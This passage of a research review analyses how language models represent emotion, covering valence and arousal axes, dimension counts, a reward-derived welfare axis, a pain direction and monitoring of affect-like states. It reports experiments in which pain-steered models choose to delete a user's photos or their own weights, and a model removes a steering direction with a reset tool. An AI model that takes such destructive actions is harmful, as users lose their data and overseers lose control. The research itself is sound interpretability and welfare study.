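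Several results suggest that directions outside the plane substantially affect refusal. Sun and colleagues steered with six individual emotion vectors, and all six raised refusals. One was excitement, which Llama rates the most arousing of the 27 emotions and among the most pleasant, so it should have lowered refusals if only valence and arousal mattered. The increase may come from the general difference between emotional and neutral text, which all six vectors contain and step 3 of the fit removes. A direction that Arditi and colleagues built for refusal in 2024 lies at 86.5 degrees to the plane, with only 0.4 percent of its squared length inside, but it changed refusal more strongly than arousal did.

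As controls, Sun and colleagues steered along three kinds of random direction, including some they call "in-plane", and found almost no effect on refusal or agreement. But a random direction in the valence-arousal plane would usually have a sizeable arousal component, so steering along it should have changed both. Either "in-plane" refers to some other plane, or steering along arousal works only if the direction is fairly exact.

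### Valence and dominance in the same Llama model

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also studied Llama 3.1 8B, mainly its base version, but they used an unsupervised method and found a different second axis. They used neutral sentences that had versions in several emotions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main directions of variation. They then suggested a name for each direction based on the order of nine categories (eight emotions and neutral) along it.

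| Component | One end | Other end | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | happy, surprise, excitement | anger, fear | valence |
| Second | fear, sadness | happy, surprise | dominance or control |
| Third | excitement, happy, envy | anger, fear | approach or avoidance |
| Fourth | surprise, fear | happy, neutral | possibly arousal |

The components seem fairly reliable. The order of the emotions on each of the first three correlates at 0.80 to 0.87 between layers of Llama, and at 0.73 to 0.86 between Llama and four other models. Their names are less certain, because Reichman and colleagues did not compare the components with human ratings. Happiness and fear lie towards opposite ends of all four components, so much of the evidence for each name would also support calling that component valence. It is also odd that surprise falls at the high-control end of the dominance axis.

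This makes it hard to say that the two studies disagree about Llama. Sun and colleagues fitted arousal and never tested for dominance, while Reichman and colleagues inferred dominance from the order of nine words. The studies also differ in their texts, the number of emotions and the tokens from which they read activations. Fitting valence, arousal and dominance ratings to both sets of vectors, with some emotions held out, would settle much of the question.

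Reichman and colleagues call their emotional subspace low-dimensional, but they use 50 dimensions, which is low only compared with the 4,096 dimensions of the model's activations. To steer the model, they trained a small network for each target emotion to shift activations within the first 40 dimensions so that the model would name that emotion when asked about a text. With this steering, Llama named the target emotion for English texts 83 percent of the time, up from 9 percent.

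They then varied the number of dimensions in three cases, chosen because steering had worked well in one, moderately in another and poorly in the third. One dimension failed in two of them, and two dimensions succeeded almost perfectly in all three. Fifteen failed in two cases, 20 worked well in all three, and 40 did worse again on anger and fear. This erratic pattern is better evidence about how the networks trained than about how many dimensions emotion has. The success with two dimensions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each network has to reach only one emotion, and a plane can contain a route to each of several emotions without containing everything that distinguishes them.

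## Emotions compared pair by pair in Gemma, Mistral and Llama models

The Claude, Gemma and Llama studies above mostly give each emotion a vector and examine how the vectors are arranged. Choi and Weber instead used classifiers to measure distances between pairs of emotions, then built a map from those distances. The map's two main axes resemble human valence and arousal, even though the participation ratio in Gemma is about 17.

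### From accuracies to a map

Choi and Weber gave Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B comments from GoEmotions, the Reddit collection that Sun and colleagues also used, and asked them to pick one emotion for each comment from a shuffled list. Gemma picked the human raters' label about 19 percent of the time and Mistral about 14 percent. Choi and Weber kept only the comments each model labelled correctly, and only categories with at least 100 of them. That left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, including neutral. Relief, pride and nervousness dropped out for both models.

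At every layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens. For each pair of categories, they took equal numbers of comments, trained a linear classifier on 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest. They used the test accuracy as the distance Dᵢⱼ between the two categories. Twenty categories make 190 pairs, so each layer of Gemma has 190 distances.

Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into coordinates. The squared distance between two points is

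dᵢⱼ² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ · xⱼ

If the points have their mean at the origin, subtracting the row and column means from the table of squared distances removes the first two terms and leaves only the dot products. As Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, show, this amounts to computing the doubly centred matrix

B = −½ J D² J, where J = I − (1/n) 11ᵀ

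Here n is the number of emotions, D² contains each distance squared, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The eigenvectors of B give the axes of the map. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each axis, so the participation ratio can be calculated from them as it is for principal components.

### A familiar plane and a count of 17

Choi and Weber compared the first two axes with ANEW's valence and arousal ratings, which cover 17 of the 28 GoEmotions categories. They rotated and rescaled each layer's map to fit the ratings as closely as possible, then checked whether it fitted better than maps with shuffled emotion labels.

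| | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 20 | 16 |
| Average accuracy of the pairwise classifiers | above 0.9 at every layer | about 0.55 to 0.89, depending on the layer |
| Layers whose map fits the human ratings | 36 of 42 | 17 of 32 |
| Participation ratio | about 17 | about 9 to 14 |
| Highest possible ratio | 19 | 15 |

Chance would produce a significant fit in about two layers of each model. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the 36 layers are not independent confirmations, but the match in Gemma is still hard to dismiss. In Mistral, the match holds in all of the last 14 layers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, had significant fits in 34 of 80 layers, mostly late ones.

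The fit is weaker evidence for arousal than for valence. The test can only rule out that the map as a whole is unrelated to the ratings, so a map that captured only valence could pass it.

The test also doesn't measure how much of the variance the plane holds. If 20 points have a participation ratio of 17, their first two axes can hold at most 21 percent of the variance (by our calculation). So the two results are compatible. The plane resembles the human one, but at least about four fifths of the variance in Gemma's distances lies outside it.

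### Why equal distances give the maximum count

A count of 17 would be remarkable if it measured how many separate qualities of emotion Gemma represents. But suppose every pair of emotions is equally easy to tell apart, with accuracy a. Since J1 = 0, the formulas reduce to two lines:

B = −½ J a²(11ᵀ − I) J = (a²/2) J

PR = ((n − 1) a²/2)² / ((n − 1)(a²/2)²) = n − 1

The second line follows because J has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 0. Points at equal distances form a regular simplex, which generalizes the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. The accuracy a cancels, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. Twenty kinds of furniture would also give 19 if a classifier separated every pair equally well. Twenty emotions that a model couldn't distinguish at all would give 19 too, because every accuracy would be 0.5.

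Choi and Weber guarded against that last case by also using 2 × accuracy − 1 as the distance, which is zero when accuracy is at chance. The ratio stayed high. But this rescaling doesn't help when nearly all the accuracies are high, as they are in Gemma.

An imaginary example shows how a valence axis can coexist with such a count. It has ten pleasant and ten unpleasant emotions, with an accuracy of 0.93 for pairs of the same valence and 0.97 for pairs of opposite valence, so only valence makes some emotions closer than others. The first axis of the map is exactly valence and has nearly twice the variance of any other axis. But the participation ratio is 18.4 with accuracy as the distance and 16.4 with the rescaled version, close to what Choi and Weber found in Gemma.

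Estimating dimensions from classifier accuracy can even produce dimensions that aren't there. If the activations for two emotions form round clouds of equal spread, with centres d standard deviations apart, the best classifier has accuracy Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is 97.7 percent for d = 4 and 99.997 percent for d = 8, so doubling the distance adds only about 2.3 percentage points. If 20 emotions lie on a straight line, with neighbours 4 standard deviations apart, their true participation ratio is 1, but the ratio computed from accuracies is 18.9.

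Neuroscientists met the same problem when comparing patterns of brain activity. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* recommends continuous measures over decoding accuracy because accuracy saturates at 100 percent. One such measure, described in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), is a cross-validated distance that adjusts for noise and keeps growing as two patterns move apart. Applying it to Choi and Weber's activations would show how much of the 17 comes from saturation.

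### What other distances give

In an appendix, Choi and Weber also measured distance without classifiers, as 1 minus the cosine between two emotions' average activations. The maps again grouped similar emotions, and the fit to the ANEW human ratings was significant across all layers, so that fit is not a by-product of the classifiers. They report no participation ratio or eigenvalues for this version, so it doesn't support the high count of dimensions.

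Studies that measured the spread of average activations directly found fewer dimensions, although they used longer lists of emotions:

| Study | Model | Concepts | What the count is based on | Count | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Weber | Gemma 2 9B | 20 | classifier accuracy | about 17 | 19 |
| Iyer and colleagues | seven models, including Gemma 2 9B tuned | 28 | mean activations on Reddit comments | roughly 8 to 12 | 27 |
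| Hollowell | Gemma 2 9B base | 171 | mean activations on stories | 7.3 | 170 |

Iyer and colleagues report an effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. It is never smaller than the participation ratio, so their participation ratios at the same layers are at most 8 to 12. They used the same Reddit collection as Choi and Weber but with more categories, so saturation is the most likely reason for the gap. They also differed from Choi and Weber in using all comments with a single label, whether or not the model classified them correctly, and in reading the activations at the last position of the prompt.

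That second choice can matter a lot. In the smallest Llama model, Iyer and colleagues measured how well unsupervised clusters matched the emotion labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was 0.171 at the last position but only 0.042 when they averaged over the whole prompt, as Choi and Weber did. Averaging probably mixes in a lot of information unrelated to emotion, such as a comment's topic and length.

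Choi and Weber also ran a better test than the participation ratio. They divided each eigenvalue by the next one and compared the ratios with those from tables with the 190 pairwise distances shuffled. The shuffled distances are still nearly equal but have no pattern, so saturation alone can't produce a significant result. The first eigenvalue stood out in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, against about two expected by chance. Choi and Weber interpret this as a valence-like axis. The test did not identify a fixed number of further axes.

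This test could miss a weaker axis such as arousal because some of the distances are noisy. Gemma correctly classified only 101 comments as *realization*, so each accuracy involving that category is measured on about 40 test comments. At a true accuracy of 95 percent, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between same-valence and opposite-valence pairs in the example above.

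The many directions outside the plane are unlikely to be pure noise. Activations for mislabelled comments usually lay closer to the boundary between the correct emotion and the model's answer than activations for correctly labelled comments did. Choi and Weber used the distances to this boundary at all layers to predict whether the model's answer was right. Their predictions were 77.6 percent accurate in Gemma, compared with 69.4 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. The corresponding figures were 85.7 and 82.2 percent in Mistral, and 80.1 and 75.6 percent in Llama. The gains are modest, and the method requires a specific alternative emotion to compare with the model's answer, but the results connect the pairwise boundaries to what the models output.

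### Is the map curved?

In Choi and Weber's maps, positive and negative emotions form two arms that meet near neutral, like the V in human ratings. Choi and Weber tested for curvature with Isomap, which links each emotion to its nearest neighbours and measures distance along the links. If the emotions lie on a bent line, Isomap straightens it.

In one dimension, Isomap preserved the emotions' neighbourhoods better than ordinary scaling did. The median improvement, on a score from 0 to 1, was 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the difference was under 0.03. The emotions can be arranged fairly well along one curve, from negative through neutral to positive, but a flat map with a few dimensions preserves their neighbourhoods almost as well. Choi and Weber call the curvature modest and consider linear methods adequate.

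Some of the bend may come from using accuracy as a distance. If a negative emotion, neutral and a positive emotion lie on a straight line, each 3 standard deviations from the next, the accuracy is 0.933 for each neighbouring pair and 0.999 for the outer pair. Using these accuracies as distances turns the line into a V with neutral at the vertex and an angle of about 65 degrees, without any effect of arousal.

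Diaconis and colleagues analysed the general effect, known as a horseshoe. They mapped members of the 2005 US House of Representatives by how often they voted differently, using a distance that levels off for large disagreements. The members formed two curves, one per party, and a model with a single left-right ordering can explain such curves. A horseshoe in an emotion map would also be consistent with ANEW, whose human ratings tend towards a V shape.

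Choi and Weber also found a V shape in brain recordings from 123 people who watched 28 film clips meant to evoke nine emotional states, including neutral. They see a possible parallel between models and brains but caution that it isn't evidence of a shared code. They again derived the distances from pairwise classifiers, so the method could explain part of the shape of both maps.

The path lengths are also ambiguous evidence of curvature. For the middle 80 percent of pairs in Gemma, the distance along the links was 1.00 to 1.80 times the straight-line distance. A regular simplex, which has no curvature, would give a similar range, with ratios of 1 for linked pairs and 2 for pairs connected through one other emotion. In Mistral the range was 0.80 to 1.42. A path can't be shorter than a straight line, so the values below 1 must come from errors in the distances or the fitted maps.

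If the curvature affects how the model works, steering along the curve should disrupt its writing less than steering straight between two emotions. Choi and Weber tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with the prompt "Write one sentence," steering between joy and anger either directly or through neutral. Three people who didn't know the conditions rated 80 sentences for pleasantness and coherence from 1 to 10. Average pleasantness was 7.29 when steering towards joy and 1.08 when steering towards anger, so the directions clearly affect the output. But the angry sentences were mostly garbled, with coherence ratings of 2.47 for the direct route and 2.40 for the route through neutral.

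The detour raised the share of recognisable English words in the angry sentences from 46 to 53 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, but the raters found the sentences no more coherent. The detour was also a weak test of curvature. The description suggests that the two pushes act at the same layers, in which case they add up to a single straight push in a somewhat different direction.

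### The odd one out among 2,180 video clips

Another way to avoid rating scales is to ask which of three items differs most from the other two. Du, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used this method in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) on 2,180 of the emotional video clips that Cowen and Keltner had used. Qwen2-VL 7B, which accepts video, judged 7.1 million triples, and Llama 3.1 70B judged 5.5 million from written descriptions of the clips.

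Du and colleagues then gave each clip i a list xᵢ of non-negative numbers, one per component, and adjusted the lists to predict the choices. The probability that clips i and j form the similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ))

A penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero. Predictions stopped improving at about 30 components, so Du and colleagues used 30 for both models.

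The 30 components are not 30 independent dimensions, though the number is close to Cowen and Keltner's 27 varieties of emotion. Du and colleagues also used 30 components for human choices simulated from Cowen and Keltner's ratings, even when the simulation was based on only 14 rating scales, which span at most 14 dimensions. There can be more components than dimensions because the components can't be negative, so a scale from unpleasant to pleasant needs one component for each end. Among the components derived from the 14 scales, one correlates with valence at 0.84 and another at −0.83.

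Some components also have little recognisable emotional content. Du and colleagues called a component interpretable if it correlated above 0.1 with any of 48 human ratings, which can mean sharing as little as 1 percent of variance. By our count from their published correlations, 12 of Llama's 30 components and 5 of Qwen2-VL's correlate below 0.2 with every rating. However, in five people who watched the clips in a scanner, Qwen2-VL's components as a set matched activity in emotion-related brain regions better than components derived from human ratings did.

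Du and colleagues could keep 95 to 99 percent of the predictive accuracy with one to four components per clip for Qwen2-VL and three or four for Llama, compared with six to ten for the simulated human choices. The overall count is still 30 because the components that matter differ from clip to clip. For example, a clip of a victory may depend on triumph and a clip of food on craving.

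## A welfare axis that matches valence and a pain direction that does not

Valence is the largest axis in most of the sets of emotion vectors above, so a model might represent everything bad along one axis. A failed task, a story about grief and an insult would then shift its activations in the same direction, and a single probe would detect all three.

*How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) rewarded and punished models in a meaningless game and found an axis that also sorts emotions by pleasantness. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a direction for pain that is almost at right angles to the directions for fear and negative emotion. Much of the conflict between these results comes from what each team subtracted.

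### Reward and punishment in an emoji maze

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outcomes and penalising others. These outcomes usually already have good or bad associations. For example, code that fails its tests is also bad code. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov wanted a reward without such associations, so they built a maze from emoji that have little emotional meaning. Reaching a triangular ruler gives a reward, reaching a card index gives a penalty, and a receipt marks ordinary path, where each step gives a very small penalty. The main experiments use a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Each turn, the model receives its coordinates and the emoji on the four neighbouring tiles as text, and it answers with one letter for the direction of its next move.

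After training, the researchers averaged the activations over runs that ended on each kind of tile. They then subtracted the average for the other two kinds:

v(reward) = a(reward) − mean of a(penalty) and a(path)

v(penalty) = a(penalty) − mean of a(reward) and a(path)

The two vectors are nearly antiparallel, so reward and punishment look like opposite ends of one axis. Part of this is automatic. If the three averages were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, there would be no special axis, yet these formulas would still give a cosine of −0.5. Han describes a better test, which measures both vectors from the path average alone. The equilateral triangle would then give +0.5, but the vectors still came out antiparallel. (The three averages do form more of a triangle than a straight line, so the axis doesn't capture every difference between them.)

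Steering with the penalty vector had four effects on tasks unrelated to the maze:

- The model gave more negative answers to questions about its own state and about the emoji.
- It fell into loops of self-doubt that interrupted sound reasoning.
- It put a lower probability on its own answers being correct.
- It refused more requests.

The reward vector did the reverse. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes the changes in confidence, backtracking and refusals as happening in lockstep.

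The axis also tracks success, with a higher score when the model answers maths and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence. The maths result is weaker evidence, though. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that the researchers measured the maths score just after telling the model whether it was right, so the score may reflect that feedback.

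Han, Chalmers and Izmailov call this a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They use the term without claiming that the system experiences anything.

### The axis is older than the maze

The axis existed before maze training. When the researchers added the vectors from a maze-trained model to the same model as it was before that training, all four steering effects appeared, and the axis still tracked correct answers. The effects also appear in models that were only pretrained on text, so the axis does not depend on training as an assistant.

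The maze training changed the link between the emoji and the axis. Vectors extracted from the untrained model's own maze runs showed little structure, and the axis did not track rewards until the model had learned the game. Swapping which emoji earned the reward gave the same results, so a hidden preference for the ruler emoji over the card index emoji cannot explain them.

The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* adds that the effects largely persist under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example moves without reward. The axis therefore seems to reflect whether the model has learned that a move is right or wrong, however it learned this.

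In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered seven models towards good or bad states while the models processed text about different zones, then let them choose between zones. The choices followed the hidden state even when the visible text was identical and only the stored keys and values differed. This dependence was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during direct preference optimisation, a stage of assistant training that uses pairs of better and worse replies. The result could still be consistent with an early origin if pretraining supplies the representation and later training makes choices depend on it. This is only a plausible reading, because Berg and Kaiser used a different direction and a different task.

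### How a cosine of 0.12 can be a match

To compare their axis with valence, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov built emotion vectors with the procedure used on Claude. Pleasant emotions fell towards the reward end of the axis and unpleasant emotions towards the penalty end. The vectors from before maze training showed little of this pattern. Of the eight recent papers that *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* surveys, theirs is the only one to follow the Claude procedure.

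Yet Williams reports a cosine of only 0.12 between the welfare axis and the first principal component of the emotion vectors. That is about six times the chance value for random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream. But its square is 0.014, so 98.6 percent of the axis's squared length is perpendicular to the valence component.

Both results can hold at once. Let p be the valence component and w the welfare axis, each of length 1. We can write

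w = 0.12p + 0.993r

where r is perpendicular to p. Suppose r is also perpendicular to every emotion vector. An emotion's score on w is then exactly 0.12 times its score on p, so w ranks the emotions precisely as valence does, and the two sets of scores correlate at 1. The cosine could be 0.12 or 0.01 without changing that. A correlation across emotions only tests the part of w that lies among the emotion vectors, and says nothing about the size of the rest.

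So the welfare axis matches valence on emotions, but most of it is something other than valence. The rest could include progress towards a goal, confidence, or details of the maze task. Williams argues that goal progress should be kept apart from valence, since people often feel more anxious as they get closer to a goal, and a calm chess player can watch their position worsen without much displeasure. An unexpected pleasant smell has valence without serving any goal.

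Williams also notes that valence usually motivates seeking more of a good state or less of a bad one, and that backtracking and refusal aren't clearly examples of this. The steering results are more direct evidence for an axis of "going well or badly" than for an axis of pleasure.

### Five kinds of pain and five controls

Tagliabue and colleagues tried to isolate pain from everything that usually accompanies it. They wrote 200 short sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Each sentence, such as a description of an injury or a rejection, ends in "I feel:", and they recorded the activation at the final token.

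| Pain | Controls |
|---|---|
| Physical | Fear: a threat, but no harm yet |
| Psychological, such as grief | Negative emotion, mainly anger and disgust |
| Social, such as humiliation | Negative world state, such as decay or taxes |
| Moral injury: acting against one's values | Bodily sensation without pain |
| Cognitive: confusion or repeated failure | Neutral statements |

To compute the pain direction, the researchers subtracted the mean activation over the five controls from the mean over the five pain categories. They then removed the principal components that explain half the variance among the control sentences, and call the result a denoised difference of means. They did this for 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and also built a second pain vector from sentences that follow a rigid template.

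On sentences left out of the fit, the chance that a random pain sentence scored higher along the direction than a random control sentence was between 0.91 and 1.00. Small models did about as well as large ones, and base models about as well as assistant models, so pretraining seems to be enough to produce this direction too.

The direction has a slight bias towards injury. Sentences about injuries that explicitly cause no pain scored below pain in every model, but above all the other controls.

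Averaged over the models, the pain direction had a cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. Sadness was the closest control to pain, at 0.38. The three negative control directions were much more similar to one another, with cosines of 0.59 to 0.73.

The cosine between pain and fear is 0.12, the same as the cosine between the welfare axis and valence. Tagliabue and colleagues count the first as evidence that pain and fear are distinct, while the welfare axis counts as aligned with valence because of how the emotions line up along it.

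### The subtraction produces most of the right angle

The controls include fear and negative emotion, so subtracting the controls' mean removes much of what pain shares with those states. We can calculate how much in a simplified case.

Measure everything from the neutral sentences. Suppose pain, fear, negative emotion and negative world state each have length 1 and consist of a shared "bad" part s plus a private part, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If any two of the four have a cosine of 0.6, the squared length of s is 0.6 and that of each private part is 0.4. Let bodily sensation, b, have length 1 and be perpendicular to all of them. Writing q for the private part of pain and f, e and w for those of the three negative controls, the recipe gives

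v = s + q − (3s + f + e + w + b)/5 = 0.4s + q − (f + e + w + b)/5

The fear direction is s + f, so

v · (s + f) = 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.4/5 = 0.16

The squared length of v is 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.4 + (3 × 0.4 + 1)/25 = 0.584, so its length is about 0.76. Dividing 0.16 by this length gives a cosine of 0.21, which means the subtraction alone lowered the cosine from 0.6 to 0.21.

The denoising step can further reduce the cosine with fear. The control sentences include both unpleasant and neutral ones, so s is probably one of the main directions in which they vary. If denoising removed s completely from v, the cosine would fall to −0.11.

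Tagliabue and colleagues recognise the problem and report two other constructions in their current version, which treat all the directions alike:

| Reference for the directions | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion | The two pain vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe: controls for pain, neutral text for the rest | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Neutral text for all | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Pooled controls for all | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

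With neutral text as the reference, pain is closer to negative emotion than fear is (0.77 against 0.66), so by that measure pain belongs with the other bad states. The choice of reference also changes the count of dimensions. We calculate from these averages that the pain, fear and negative-emotion directions have an uncentred participation ratio of 2.2 under the original recipe and 1.6 with a common neutral reference. Both cases use the same sentences and models, except that the figures with the neutral reference leave out the two Gemma 3 27B models.

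The near-orthogonality is therefore mostly a product of the method. Pain does have a distinct component, since the two pain vectors, which came from differently written sentences, still have a similarity of 0.80 after the pooled controls are removed. But any concept with some distinct content would leave a remainder after this subtraction. If fear were the target and pain were among its controls, the same method would probably produce a "fear axis" that looked just as separate.

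The neutral reference may instead overstate the similarity between pain and negative emotion, because emotional first-person sentences differ from neutral ones in ways unrelated to unpleasantness. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared the pain direction in Llama 3.1 8B with directions for other emotions, built like the original fear direction, and found a cosine of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. A direction for badness should not have a positive cosine with joy. The most likely explanation is that the joy and anger directions both contain a general emotional component, which may also account for some of the 0.77 cosine between pain and negative emotion. Nobody has published the cosine between pain and joy when both directions use the neutral reference.

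A sentence's vocabulary, combined with the subtraction, is enough to make pain look nearly orthogonal to fear. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis using fixed word vectors averaged over each sentence instead of a language model. These averages separated pain from the controls at 0.85 to 0.88 on held-out sentences. They also reproduced the pattern in the table, with a large overlap under the neutral reference and a small overlap under the other two.

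The word vectors captured less than the language models in some respects. They barely separated pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), and their overlap with sadness was smaller, at 0.10 to 0.19.

### Harm to whoever speaks next

Conversations provide a better argument for a separate direction. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short scenarios in which a user mistreats the model, describes their own suffering, or talks about something neutral. They read the activation just before the reply and standardised the scores within each model. They later added 60 messages of praise, compassion and validation addressed to the model as a control.

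| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user's own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Kindness to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

Harm to the model scored higher than user suffering on the pain axis in all 25 models, while user suffering scored higher on fear and negative emotion. The highest pain scores were for gaslighting (+0.85) and repeated rejection of the model's work (+0.72). Threats of shutdown scored +0.70 on fear but only +0.23 on pain, as one would expect if the model treats them as future harm. A user's migraine or broken arm scored −1.43 on pain, the lowest of all 21 categories.

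This pattern doesn't look like valence, but it isn't purely about harm either, since kindness scores well above the user's suffering and also above neutral conversation. Harm to the model scores 1.03 points above user suffering, and kind messages still score 0.57 points above it. Those 0.57 points may come from the difference between talking to the listener and talking about oneself. The subtraction may also lower the score for suffering, because the pain vector contains a small negative amount of whatever is specific to fear and to negative emotion, and conversations about suffering contain a lot of both.

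Two further controls show that the target of the harm matters. When users aimed nearly the same insults at themselves ("I'm an idiot"), the pain score fell by between 0.39 and 0.51, at least about twice the drop in fear. Averaged word vectors captured almost none of the gap between harm to the model and user suffering, with values from −0.44 to +0.30.

The "self" here may just be whoever speaks next. When the researchers gave every line to the assistant and measured at the point where the user was about to answer, harm still scored +0.46 and suffering −0.52. Giving the model a different identity, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot, changed little. Emotion vectors in Claude also distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, but are not specific to the assistant.

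### The relief button

Animals in pain will often work for a painkiller, so Tagliabue and colleagues gave steered models a button described as relieving their pain. They first fine-tuned the three models, all Qwen 2.5 assistants, to stop replying that an AI has no feelings. In each trial the model had to press one of two buttons. Pressing the relief button sometimes also did harm, such as deleting the user's photos of their children, and the other button was usually connected to nothing.

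In one condition, the relief button turned the steering off. In the control condition, it did nothing, though the model got the same feedback ("Done"). If the model was pressing the button for relief, it should stop once the button had worked and continue when the button was a sham. Other runs used a random direction of equal length or no steering.

At first the results looked like relief-seeking. The 32-billion-parameter model chose relief even though it meant losing the photos 55 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent under random steering and never without steering. It also pressed again more often after a sham press than after a real one.

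Three checks contradict that reading:

- With a free relief button and an inert switch, the steered model chose relief 56 percent of the time, less than the unsteered model's 86 percent.
- A button that only deleted the photos, with no mention of relief, was more popular (75 percent) than the one that promised relief (55 percent).
- The gap between sham and real presses was 58 points under pain and 52 under a random direction, so it mostly shows whether any steering is on.

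The pain vector instead makes the model choose destructive options, including ones that harm it. These are the percentages of first choices in the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Option, and the alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5 | 21 | 9 | 58 | 75 |
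| Delete the photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Delete the photos, or delete spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| End the conversation, or continue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Fear has little more effect here than a random direction, while pain has a large effect. This is causal evidence that they differ, and the sentences' shared vocabulary can't explain the difference. Sadness is in between, with an effect like pain's when the alternative is doing nothing but a far weaker one when the alternative is the lamp.

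The effect of the steering is less clear. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press, and separately which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52 percent of prompts. This looks more like a pull towards the harmful option than a considered preference for it. Steering did not impair factual recall (69 percent correct, against 68.5 without steering), so the model was not generally broken. However, only a narrow range of strengths was usable. At one and a half times the standard strength, the model's choices depended on which button came first.

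The effect also did not appear without steering. Conversations where a user mistreats the model naturally raise the pain score. In 140 such conversations, the model made 560 choices and never chose to delete the photos.

Removing the pain direction did not settle its role either. In 24 of 25 models, the replies to hostile users stayed essentially the same, but most of the models had shown no distress before the removal, so there was little to change. The exception was the smallest Gemma 2 assistant, which took the hostility for a joke in 17 of 100 replies when the researchers removed the main pain direction and in 26 when they removed both pain directions. It never did so when they removed a fear, negative-emotion or random direction.

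Given a reset tool with no explanation of its purpose, OLMo-2 32B removed Berg and Kaiser's negative-valence direction on 21 to 35 percent of turns. It removed the pain direction on only 2 to 5 percent, less often than random directions (7 to 9 percent). If the negative-valence and pain directions both simply represented "bad", the model should treat them alike. Tagliabue and colleagues warn that the figures come from separate runs.

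### A joint test in one model

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. The welfare axis sorts emotions by valence but lies mostly outside the valence component. The pain direction shares a large part with other bad states until the procedure for constructing it removes that part, and the remainder still affects choices. A model could easily have one component common to everything bad and separate components for pain, fear and failure.

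To measure how large each part is, one would need all the directions from the same model, at the same layer and token position. Qwen3 8B would be a reasonable choice, since it is among the 25 pain models and is a close relative of the main maze model. The test could run as follows:

1. Train the model in the maze and extract the reward and penalty vectors. Build the pain, fear, sadness and joy directions from matched sentences, and the 171 emotion vectors from stories.
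2. Compute all the cosines twice, once with a neutral reference and once with a pooled reference that includes pleasant categories. Split the sentences in half to see how closely two estimates of the same direction agree, because noise lowers every cosine.
3. Score the same conversations on every direction and correlate the scores. Include failed tasks without hostility and hostility without failure, since the maze vectors come from the first kind of situation and the pain scores are highest for the second.
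4. Split the neutral-reference pain direction into the part along the welfare axis and the part perpendicular to it. Steer with each part at equal strength, using many random directions as controls.
5. Run both sets of behavioural tests under every condition, so that pain steering also faces the backtracking and confidence tests and welfare steering faces the lamp and the photos.

Step 4 would be the most informative. If a single axis represents everything bad, the part of the pain direction along the welfare axis should cause the self-doubt, the refusals and the destructive choices, and the perpendicular part should have no more effect than a random direction. If pain is separate, the perpendicular part should still lead the model to delete the photos when it could turn on the lamp instead. The existing button results favour a separate pain direction, because most of what pain shares with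 fear and negative emotion had already been removed from the vector used there. Nobody has yet offered the same buttons to a model steered along the welfare axis.

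## Monitoring: what a few axes show and what they miss

A developer who wants to monitor a model's affect-like representations while it works has to decide how many numbers to watch. Projecting the activations onto 171 emotion vectors gives 171 scores for every token, far more than a person can follow. The obvious way to reduce this number is to keep only valence and arousal.

For some purposes, valence alone is quite informative. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used the choices to give each activity a preference score, then recorded the emotion scores while Claude read a question about it. Preference scores correlated with *blissful* scores at 0.71 and with *hostile* scores at −0.74. These two vectors lie at opposite ends of the valence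 axis, and each therefore accounts for about half of the variation in preference scores.

### Two states at one point in the plane

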